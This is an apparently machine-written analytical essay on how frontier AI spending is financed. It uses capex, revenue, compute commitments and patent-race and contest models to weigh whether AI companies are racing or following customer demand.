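# What the money behind frontier AI shows about commercial racing: capital spending, financing and revenue

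## How frontier AI is paid for, and what would count as evidence of a race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, develop them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Training these models and using them to answer requests both take enormous numbers of specialized chips, and this computing capacity is known as "compute". OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest data centers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and Oracle is sometimes included.

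Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, estimates that the four main hyperscalers together plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets. Spending on that scale could be a race, as many people call it, or a response to customers who are already waiting. Telling the two apart requires knowing who pays whom and understanding a few accounting measures, because the same company can look rich on one and short of money on another.

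### Two dollars

Anthropic is the easiest lab to follow because it published a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Investors had put $141.1 billion into the company by June 30, 2026, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), and on that date it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. So the company has probably not spent most of its investors' money so far. On November 17 it proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

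When such a dollar is spent, it is more likely to go to compute than to anything else. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The main recipients are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented chips from SpaceX. The cloud companies spend part of this revenue on electricity and staff, and part on more capacity. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 percent to data centers. Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom receive their share from the server spending.

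A cloud company has to buy chips before it can rent them out, so it spends its own or borrowed money first and recovers it from the lab over several years, if the lab survives and keeps paying. Some compute spending doesn't go through cloud companies at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, broke down the compute bill in Anthropic's draft prospectus. The bill included $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. It also included more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips from Broadcom.

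When a software firm pays Anthropic directly to use its model, Claude, Anthropic gets the full payment. If the firm buys through a cloud company's marketplace, the cloud company keeps a cut, and Anthropic and OpenAI record such sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that this share was 20 cents on the dollar.

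Much of the money from customers, like the money from investors, is spent on compute. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, so about 58 cents of each revenue dollar went to compute, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue and had to cover the difference with other money.

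*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, meaning work on models and methods from which the company hopes to earn later. Less than an estimated third went to serving customers, which is less than 18 cents per dollar of the company's $16.3 billion revenue.

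OpenAI's customers covered much less of its costs, at least in 2025. The company has not filed that year's accounts with the US securities regulator, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained an audited statement and the *Financial Times* verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the statement showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft. That is $2.60 of cost for each dollar from customers. Some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. OpenAI had to cover the rest of the gap with money from investors, lenders or its existing cash.

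A chip maker's sales are weak evidence about motives because they rise in the same way whether the money came from a satisfied customer or a hopeful investor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make the money harder to trace because they have invested in Anthropic and both supply it and buy its products, so some of the money returns to the companies it came from. A careless total can also count one dollar several times, as a lab's funding, then as its expense, then as a cloud company's revenue and then as a chip maker's. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that venture capital, corporate capital expenditure and public research money are different statistical categories, and that comparisons across them can exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is.

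### Profit, cash and promises

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things that last, such as buildings, servers and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the asset to last, and the amount deducted from profit each year is called depreciation. A $60 million batch of servers with a six-year life reduces profit by $10 million a year. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, so it falls by the full $60 million when the company pays for the servers.

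The two measures can move in opposite directions for years. Suppose a cloud company starts with $120 million in the bank. It buys only servers, gives them a six-year life and takes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. Leave out tax and interest, and let its sales grow quickly. In millions of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 50 | 80 | 120 |
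| Capex | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Profit (cash from operations minus depreciation) | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) | −10 | −40 | −60 |
| Cash left at year end | 110 | 70 | 10 |

Profit correctly shows growth of half, even though the bank balance falls from $120 million to $10 million. If the company stopped buying servers in year 4 and kept its customers, it would generate $120 million of free cash that year, so negative free cash flow can be a sign of trouble or just of growth. Profit also depends on a guess about how long servers last. With a three-year life, annual depreciation would be $20 million, $60 million and $120 million, and profit would fall from $30 million to $20 million to zero. The guess matters for AI because, as Marciniak notes, newer and more efficient generations of AI chips soon replace the old ones.

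Alphabet was in roughly this position in the third quarter of 2026. Operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 30 percent from a year earlier to $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Capex reached a record $51.4 billion and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, as Gerut reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Capex was 121 percent of operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, by the figures in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Part of the shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from buying inventory for chip systems that Alphabet sells to others. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years and data centers over seven to 40 years.

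Net profit can mislead for a different reason. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of only $567 million. Most of the net loss was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the convertible notes Anthropic had issued, which are loans that can turn into shares, had risen in value.

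A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. These commitments are the largest figures in AI finance and the easiest to misread. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes a filing in which Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion, or 8 percent, falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the remainder between 2031 and 2045. The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so readers calculated their own. Forlini got $542–567 billion, and Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

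Some commitments are more binding than others. Some of Anthropic's are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum payment even if it uses less capacity. Others have allowed cancellation. SpaceX described an agreement with Anthropic worth about $45 billion over three years in its share filing, and Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers* notes that either side can end it on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Anthropic and SpaceX have since signed further deals, perhaps on other terms. Such a commitment shows what a company expects to need, but it is weaker evidence than money already spent.

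Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds a month of subscriptions times 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while its actual revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. A fast-growing company's run rate will exceed its revenue over the past year, and whether next year's revenue matches it depends on whether customers stay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August 2026, but this sum mixes the two companies' different ways of booking cloud sales. A source told Axios that Anthropic's figure would drop by 6 to 10 percent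 if it counted only its net share of those sales, which would still have left it some $19–21 billion ahead of OpenAI.

### When spending is a race

In a commercial race, companies spend more, or sooner, than they otherwise would because their rivals are spending. This definition depends on what a company would spend if its rivals spent less, which nobody can observe.

If a company with capex of $100 billion would cut back to $70 billion if its rivals all halved their budgets, racing accounts for $30 billion of its spending. If it would still spend $100 billion, none of its spending is due to racing. It might also spend more, because it would gain customers its rivals could no longer serve. Large spending alone therefore doesn't show that a company is racing, since a company with no rivals and plenty of customers would also build a great deal.

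The words "or sooner" need the same care. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) quotes the filing in which Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Anthropic said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. A company would pay extra for speed if it were in a race, but also if it had paying customers and no machines to serve them. Knowing how much of the expensive capacity was used to train new models and how much to serve customers' requests would help separate the two explanations.

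Companies occasionally come close to answering the hypothetical question themselves. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, took it to mean that the company will slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the development of better AI. This suggests that Anthropic's conduct depends on what its rivals do. But these statements concern the pace of development more than the size of a budget, and lawyers encourage companies to describe every competitive threat in a prospectus, so the statements deserve only limited weight.

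In a state-driven race, governments competing with each other set the size, timing or purpose of the spending. The comparison is then between what the company spends and what it would spend if the rival government gave up. State money alone doesn't make a race state-driven, because a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) may buy a lab's shares for the financial return, as a pension fund would.

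The difference would matter if the American and Chinese governments agreed to stop competing over AI. If their rivalry sets the level of spending, much of the reason for that spending would disappear. If the race is commercial, Amazon would still be competing with Google, and OpenAI with Anthropic, so the agreement would not end the race by itself. The governments would also have to turn it into rules for the companies, probably for all the leading ones at once, since a company that held back alone would expect to lose ground. If spending mostly follows customers' orders, most of it would continue even if both the government and commercial rivalries ended.

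### Four explanations and a way to choose between them

Companies may be racing for dominance, spending ahead of their rivals because they expect the leader to take most of the market. They may be meeting demand by building what paying customers have ordered or soon will. Hype may be driving the spending, with investors and suppliers funding purchases that future cash flows cannot justify. Or governments and investors may be paying to make their own country more powerful than its rivals.

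All four can be true at once, of different payers. A cloud company may build because its order book is full, while the lab that placed the orders is racing and the fund that backs the lab hopes to sell its shares at a higher price. Even a single boom can rest on both real demand and bad prices. Marciniak notes that capex by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Several large carriers failed, yet demand for digital communication kept growing. So proof that customers want AI would not show that the spending is sound. Marciniak adds that profitable companies with large cash flows are doing much of today's investing, unlike the indebted newcomers of the 1990s. That is a fair point, but it is getting weaker. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow over 12 months fell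 from $209 billion to $62 billion within a year.

These explanations overlap so much that people can easily find facts to fit the one they favor. A fact supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. For example, suppose someone gives even odds that a hypothetical cloud company is "mainly racing" or "mainly following demand", and the company then announces record capex. If that announcement was, say, 90 percent likely under either explanation, the odds stay even.

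Then a rival cancels a large data center. Within three months the company cancels one too, although its own backlog of orders is still growing. Suppose the company had a 30 percent chance of canceling if it is mainly racing and a 5 percent chance if it is mainly following demand. The cancellation is six times as likely under racing, so someone who began at even odds would move to six to one for racing, or about 86 percent. A skeptic who began at four to one against racing would end at six to four in favor, or 60 percent. Had the company carried on building, the chances would have been 70 and 95 percent, and someone who began at even odds would drop to about 42 percent for racing. Carrying on building is therefore evidence against racing, but much weaker than the evidence a cancellation gives for it.

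In real cases nobody knows these probabilities, and sensible people will disagree about them, but the direction and rough size of the ratio are often clear enough to use. One common mistake is to count the same evidence twice, as when three newspapers describe one prospectus. Another is to compare too few explanations. If the same nervous lender had backed both data centers in the example, the two cancellations might be as likely under hype as under racing, in which case they would not be evidence for one over the other.

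## The case that companies are racing for market dominance

People who believe AI companies are racing usually argue that a modest lead could turn into a large and lasting share of the market, so finishing second would be much worse than finishing first. They conclude that each company has reason to spend more than it would if it had no competitors, even though all of them would be richer if they all held back. Executives have publicly said something close to the first claim for years.

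### What executives say about spending too little

Alphabet's capex was $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024, about a quarter of what it is now. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held that July, the Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether cloud companies might be overbuilt within a year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He said Alphabet could use surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business for years, while not investing to be "at the front" had much more significant downsides.

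Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same argument in September 2025. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in building too slowly if superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans, turned out to be possible (Fortune, 2025). Meta had recently committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, including on new hires and other business costs as well as data centers. Zuckerberg has since written a long essay that calls concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), so he seems to take seriously the possibility that AI ends up in few hands.

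Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has spoken more firmly about the opportunity as the company's budget has grown. In October 2024, when Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, Fortune (2024) quoted him calling it "a maybe once in a lifetime" opportunity. On the October 2026 call, with $220 billion planned for the year, Fitzgerald quotes him as saying "this is a once in a lifetime opportunity" and "We can fund this plan". Jassy granted that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow for the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. A Chinese account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), gives the figure a year earlier as plus $14.8 billion and also quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon must invest to keep its lead.

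Alphabet's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 offers better evidence than any of these phrases, because it describes a choice that keeps customers waiting. According to the summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management said that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, go first to developing frontier AI and only then to products such as Search and to cloud customers. A company that was mainly following demand would be more likely to serve the waiting customers first. But better models also bring in later customers, so such a company might still put development first.

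Pichai and Zuckerberg are weighing the risk of building too much against the risk of building too little. Their argument is stronger for companies that can reuse spare capacity, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company can build $200 billion of capacity. If it builds and doesn't need the capacity, it can reuse half and loses $100 billion. If it doesn't build and turns out to need the capacity, it misses $1 trillion in profit, after building costs. It should build if the chance of needing the capacity is above about 9 percent. A lab with no other use for the machines could lose its entire value if it built capacity it didn't need. If that lab was worth $900 billion, the chance would have to be above about 47 percent.

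This may be why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounds so different. He expects extremely capable AI within a few years, and an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed whether Anthropic was underinvesting in compute given that belief. A data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, so the company has to commit before it knows its revenue. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if he bought $1 trillion of compute and revenue came to $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Tenfold growth that arrived a year late would be enough to bankrupt the company. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a speaker says that if you buy too much, "you go out of business", and if you buy too little, "you're not at the frontier". Anthropic may have had to rent some of its expensive short-term compute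 in the third quarter because it had been cautious earlier.

A company can regret building too little even if it has no rivals. If Amazon had no competitors, most of the customers it couldn't serve this year would still be there next year, and it would lose a year's profit on them. Rivals could take those customers permanently. These statements therefore support the race view only to the extent that "too late" means "after someone else", and Pichai's remark about being at the front is closer to that meaning than Jassy's about a lifetime's opportunity. In 2026, Jassy wrote on Amazon's website that the company was not spending "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the year's cloud capex. Executives also make such statements to investors who have to tolerate negative cash flow, which gives them a reason to say the opportunity can't be missed, whether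 or not that is why they are spending.

### How a prize turns into spending

Economists have studied this kind of rivalry since the late 1970s using models of patent races, in which several companies seek the same invention and only the first to find it profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which examines when AI companies would slow down voluntarily, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this research to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In these early models, each company makes a single investment choice, and investing more raises its chance of finding the invention in any given year.

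Suppose the invention is worth $1 trillion, companies discount future money at 10 percent a year, and each company's research succeeds at a rate of 20 percent a year. A company's expected prize is $1 trillion times its own success rate, divided by the sum of the discount rate and every company's success rate. Alone, the company can expect 0.2/0.3 of $1 trillion, or $667 billion. With three equal rivals, it can expect 0.2/0.9, or $222 billion. The three rivals reduce the value of taking part by two thirds, but they don't reduce the value of speeding up. Doubling its own success rate gains the company $133 billion when it is alone and $141 billion when it has three rivals. With nine rivals the gain drops to $79 billion, so a company has less incentive to speed up in a crowded race than in a race among a few.

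Whether rivals make each company spend more depends on how the companies pay for research. In Loury's model, they pay once, at the start, and each invests less as more companies join, although the invention still comes sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, they pay by the year until one of them wins. Finishing early also ends the bills, and each company spends faster the more rivals it has. Data centers are more like Loury's single payment, and compute on short contracts is more like Lee and Wilde's yearly payments. Dasgupta and Stiglitz studied how the speed of research under competition compares with what would be best for society.

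AI companies also watch each other. Fudenberg and others (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) built models in which companies see and react to their rivals' progress. A company that is visibly behind, and can only catch up step by step, has little reason to keep spending, because the leader can match any increase. The follower may then quit even if the lead is small, which economists call preemption. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance by finding a better training method, both have reason to continue. A company might also announce an enormous building program partly to discourage others from starting theirs.

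AI development has no single finish line, so a contest may describe it better than a patent race. In the standard contest model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Call the prize V. If one company spends x and all the others together spend Y, it can expect to win V·x/(x + Y), and it pays x whether it wins or not. It does best to keep adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal companies, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

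x = (n − 1)V/n² for each company, and (n − 1)V/n in total.

With four companies and a prize of $2 trillion, each spends $375 billion and together they spend $1.5 trillion. The table shows spending for other numbers of companies, in billions of dollars.

| Companies | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 2,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
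| 3 | 444 | 1,333 | 222 |
| 4 | 375 | 1,500 | 125 |
| 8 | 219 | 1,750 | 31 |

These sums cover the whole contest rather than a single year, and the prize is the present value of future profits, which is much smaller than future revenue. The $2 trillion is only an illustration, but the scale is not absurd. By Fitzgerald's count, the four main hyperscalers have spent more than that on capital spending over their lifetimes, on AI and everything else.

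If the four companies could agree to spend $1 billion each, their odds of winning would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $499 billion instead of $125 billion. But a company that broke the agreement and spent $74 billion would raise its chance of winning from 25 to 96 percent. The core of the race view is that this incentive can drive up spending even if no company is greedy or foolish.

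In the contest model, companies can race without copying each other's spending, so watching for copying is an unreliable way to detect a race. If three of the four companies halved their budgets, the fourth would do best to raise its own from $375 billion to $498 billion, because each dollar would now add more to its chance of winning. It would spend less than $375 billion only if the others cut their budgets by more than eight ninths. Yet all of its original $375 billion is due to racing, since it would spend almost nothing with no rivals. In Lee and Wilde's model, the fourth company would cut its spending when the others cut theirs.

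Companies spend more when they are evenly matched. Two equal companies competing for $1 trillion each spend $250 billion. If one gets half as much out of each dollar as the other, each spends $222 billion, and if it gets a tenth as much, each spends $83 billion.

Sharing the market may not reduce spending. If the companies divide it in proportion to their spending, each of the four gets $500 billion for certain instead of a one-in-four chance of $2 trillion, and each still spends $375 billion. Spending falls if part of each company's share doesn't depend on how much it spends. For example, if customers deliberately spread half their business evenly over the four suppliers, the companies compete for only the remaining $1 trillion, and each spends $187.5 billion.

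The prize may also grow as companies spend, because more compute makes better products. If every dollar anyone spends adds 50 cents to the prize, each of the four companies spends $750 billion. They spend $3 trillion in total, the prize grows to $3.5 trillion, and each still expects a profit of only $125 billion. So the spending can create a lot of real value for customers even if all of it is due to rivalry. If every dollar added more than a dollar to the prize, a company with no rivals would also build as much as it could, and a race would not be needed to explain the spending. Much of the disagreement between the race view and the demand view is about how much each dollar adds to the prize, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

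### What could make the prize lopsided

All this assumes that being ahead brings a large reward. Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, so the largest seller has the lowest cost per user. In *Power Couple?*, which models AI growth and energy investment, Gui and Dai (2026) add that breakthroughs open up new uses and that wider use generates data that improves the product, so small advantages compound. They also allow for returns that flatten as the main uses become saturated, and when they add a second developer, competition cuts profit margins.

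Pichai said on the 2024 call that models were "converging towards a sort of base capabilities". If that is still true, sellers have to recover their fixed costs from customers who have close substitutes. Scale would then explain why few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, but it would not imply that only one will survive there. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another substitute. If a free model is a few months behind the best one, the leader can charge a large premium only for tasks where the difference in capability matters.

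The most dramatic argument that first place is worth far more than second is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose a lab is three months ahead, and its better model lets it work 20 percent faster than its rival. A year later it is more than five months ahead, and the gap keeps widening. The lead might not grow if rivals can copy methods or hire the people who know them, or if both labs are short of chips rather than ideas. Alphabet's rule of putting frontier development first makes sense if management believes something like this. But Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's October 2026 calls. Investors mostly ask about cash, so this is only weak evidence against the view that those companies are racing for superintelligence.

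The order of the leading labs has also changed. In 2025 OpenAI led in revenue. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue reached $9–10 billion that year, The Decoder reported, though that may have been an annualized figure. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was well above OpenAI's. Since a smaller company overtook the leader within a year, leads have not compounded much so far, at least in sales. This counts against the idea that the market is about to settle on one permanent winner. It also shows that followers can leapfrog the leader, and in the patent-race models all firms keep spending when that is possible.

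Control of chips and power could lock rivals out more directly. Fitzgerald quotes figures showing that at the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters and can see its large capacity deals into 2029. Companies without such contracts have to wait. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

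But the owners of scarce capacity keep selling it to competitors. Alphabet has begun selling TPU systems to others, and Amazon intends to offer its own AI chips outside its cloud from late 2027. Epoch AI found that Google had promised conditional support for loans that finance data centers for Anthropic, which competes directly with Google DeepMind. A company trying to deny its rivals compute would be unlikely to do that. Alphabet seems instead to keep the best capacity for itself and sell the rest. Its long contracts would also become a burden if the shortage ended and prices fell.

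Jassy argued on the October call that AI models won't lock customers in. He expects that within two to three years, six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95 percent of workloads, and most customers will use several. He said people always assume that the early leader will be the only choice, and "it's never the case". His example was TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI systems, which people expected to dominate until a rival called PyTorch overtook it. Amazon has an interest in this view, because its Bedrock service sells access to many companies' models and does better if no single one wins. Bedrock's volume grew almost 17-fold in a year, which shows that customers like the service but doesn't show how often they switch models.

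Lock-in may be stronger in the cloud than in models. Jassy described a cycle in which customers move their data and applications to Amazon's cloud and run AI close to that data, which leads them to buy more storage and ordinary computing. If he is right, Amazon has good reason to compete for cloud customers even if no AI model ever dominates, and his two claims are consistent. Some customers resist cloud lock-in too. Scott Morrell, who runs the cloud services provider Centroid Systems, told Millward that about 40 percent of the company's new work combines Oracle's cloud with another provider's.

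There is therefore fairly strong evidence against one lab becoming the lasting winner, but weaker evidence against a few cloud companies dominating. Companies can race even if no single one wins. In the example where customers spread half their business evenly, the four companies still spend $750 billion in total.

### When each gain in skill is worth more than the last

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a different explanation for overspending. It models people investing in their education, and Kuhle extends the model by analogy to companies training AI. Earnings are A·e^(cy), where y is skill, A is a constant, and c measures how strongly technology magnifies skill. Each extra point of skill therefore multiplies earnings by the same factor. If a point adds 10 percent, it is worth $1 billion a year to a company earning $10 billion and $10 billion a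 year to one earning $100 billion. Each point is worth more than the last, whereas in most investment models returns diminish until the company should stop investing. Under many assumptions about how money turns into skill, Kuhle's model implies that the company should invest until lenders refuse to give it more.

Kuhle considers a case in which average skill rises with the logarithm of investment, so each doubling of investment adds the same amount of skill. Expected earnings then grow as investment to the power c. If c is 0.8, doubling the investment raises expected earnings by 74 percent, and the company eventually stops increasing its investment. If c is 1.2, doubling raises them by 130 percent, and the company never has a reason to stop.

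Another version of the model adds rivalry by making part of the return depend on being better than average, as it would if a slightly better chatbot took a disproportionate share of users. Each company treats the average as fixed, but when they all invest, the average rises and that part of everyone's gain cancels out. If half of the return is relative and c is 0.8, Kuhle's equations imply that each company invests about 3.2 times as much as would be best for all of them together. Kuhle expects that the investment won't pay off for most companies, and compares the result to a student loan crisis.

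Kuhle cites Google's plan to spend $185 billion on AI capex in 2026, after a 2025 cash flow of $165 billion, as evidence that companies are spending to the limits of their means. Alphabet's negative free cash flow in the third quarter is consistent with this. But Alphabet also told investors in October to expect a significant increase in capex in 2027, which a company already at its borrowing limit could not easily promise. Kuhle's values for c come from American household incomes and IQ scores, and nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

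The model is also hard to use as proof of a race, because the result that investment reaches the borrowing limit comes from the version without rivalry. Gui and Dai find something similar for a single developer, who pushes to the frontier whenever the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy it takes. So a company that spends all it can borrow may just be facing steep returns. It would be racing only to the extent that those returns depend on beating others.

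### What the race view predicts about spending and finance

If companies are mainly racing, the following should hold, and most of it should hold less well if they are mainly filling orders.

- Companies commit money well before customers do. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's capacity, roughly $35 billion for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centers, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Meta says its AI agent, Muse, will be profitable only after a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency and once revenue reaches scale. Both cases fit a race, although Anthropic's revenue did arrive, so its lenders may simply have forecast demand well.
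- When compute is short, work on the next model comes before customers who would pay today.
- Spending depends on access to money more than on orders. Companies run down their free cash flow, borrow and sell shares, and tighter credit cuts construction even where the order book is full. The hype explanation predicts this too.
- Companies spend most when they are nearly level. One that falls far behind gives up or gambles on a leap, and a leader that breaks away can ease off.
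- News that one lab has pulled ahead raises its value and lowers its rivals'. If demand is the main driver, good news about AI should lift most of them together.
- The companies as a group earn poor returns even if AI is a great success. In the winner-takes-all example each company expects $125 billion on an outlay of $375 billion, but three of the four get nothing back. Lenders who understand this will want a guarantee from a company that doesn't depend on one lab's success. Broadcom and Google have both given conditional support of this kind for Anthropic's capacity.
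- A binding agreement that made every company cut back would reduce spending far more than one company's withdrawal, which could even lead the others to spend more.

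## The case that the spending follows paying demand

The simplest explanation for the spending is that customers want more AI than companies can supply. If so, a cloud company orders servers because its existing ones are full, and it would keep ordering them even if its rivals stopped. The evidence comes mostly from company accounts. Cloud businesses are profitable and their revenue is growing quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, earn far more from customers than they did a year ago. Anthropic's operations now roughly break even, though OpenAI's are far from doing so.

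### Cloud revenue and order books

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Xinhua reported. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 39 percent to $45.98 billion (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion. Microsoft had never before published Azure's revenue for a single quarter (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Together, the three businesses took in about $110 billion, $39 billion more than a year earlier. These totals include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI.

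Google Cloud's profit is better evidence of paying demand than its revenue. Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, or from about 24 to 36 percent of revenue. Operating income is measured after depreciation, so this percentage would normally fall if a company were installing machines that customers didn't want. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because machines don't start to depreciate until they are in service, and part of the cost of this year's expansion will appear in the accounts later.

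Microsoft also publishes the value of signed business contracts that it has yet to deliver on, known as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) reports that this backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73 percent in a year. That is more than two and a half years of revenue for Microsoft's whole cloud business at the third quarter's rate. However, most of the increase came in late 2025. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that the backlog had reached $625 billion and that about 45 percent of it came from OpenAI. The backlog therefore grew by only about 8 percent in the next nine months, and much of its value depends on OpenAI's ability to pay.

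Microsoft has told investors for some time that demand exceeds supply. On the October 2025 earnings call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of capacity for many quarters, and that she had expected it to catch up but demand was still rising. The latest results fit her account. In July Microsoft forecast Azure growth of about 45 percent before currency effects, and growth came in at 48 percent. The company spent $45.2 billion on capex in the quarter, although it had forecast more than $50 billion. Late deliveries from suppliers probably explain part of the gap. Microsoft sold more than it planned while building less, so it is unlikely to be short of customers.

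Existing customers seem to be using more AI too. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than 75 percent in the quarter, and that use of paid credits for AI agents on its programming site GitHub more than doubled. Microsoft gave only growth rates, and the starting numbers may have been small.

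### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in more every six hours than in all of 2023. The table gives quarterly revenue in billions of dollars. The figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates and totals that Forlini and Parekh report.

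| Quarter | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 91% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 47% |

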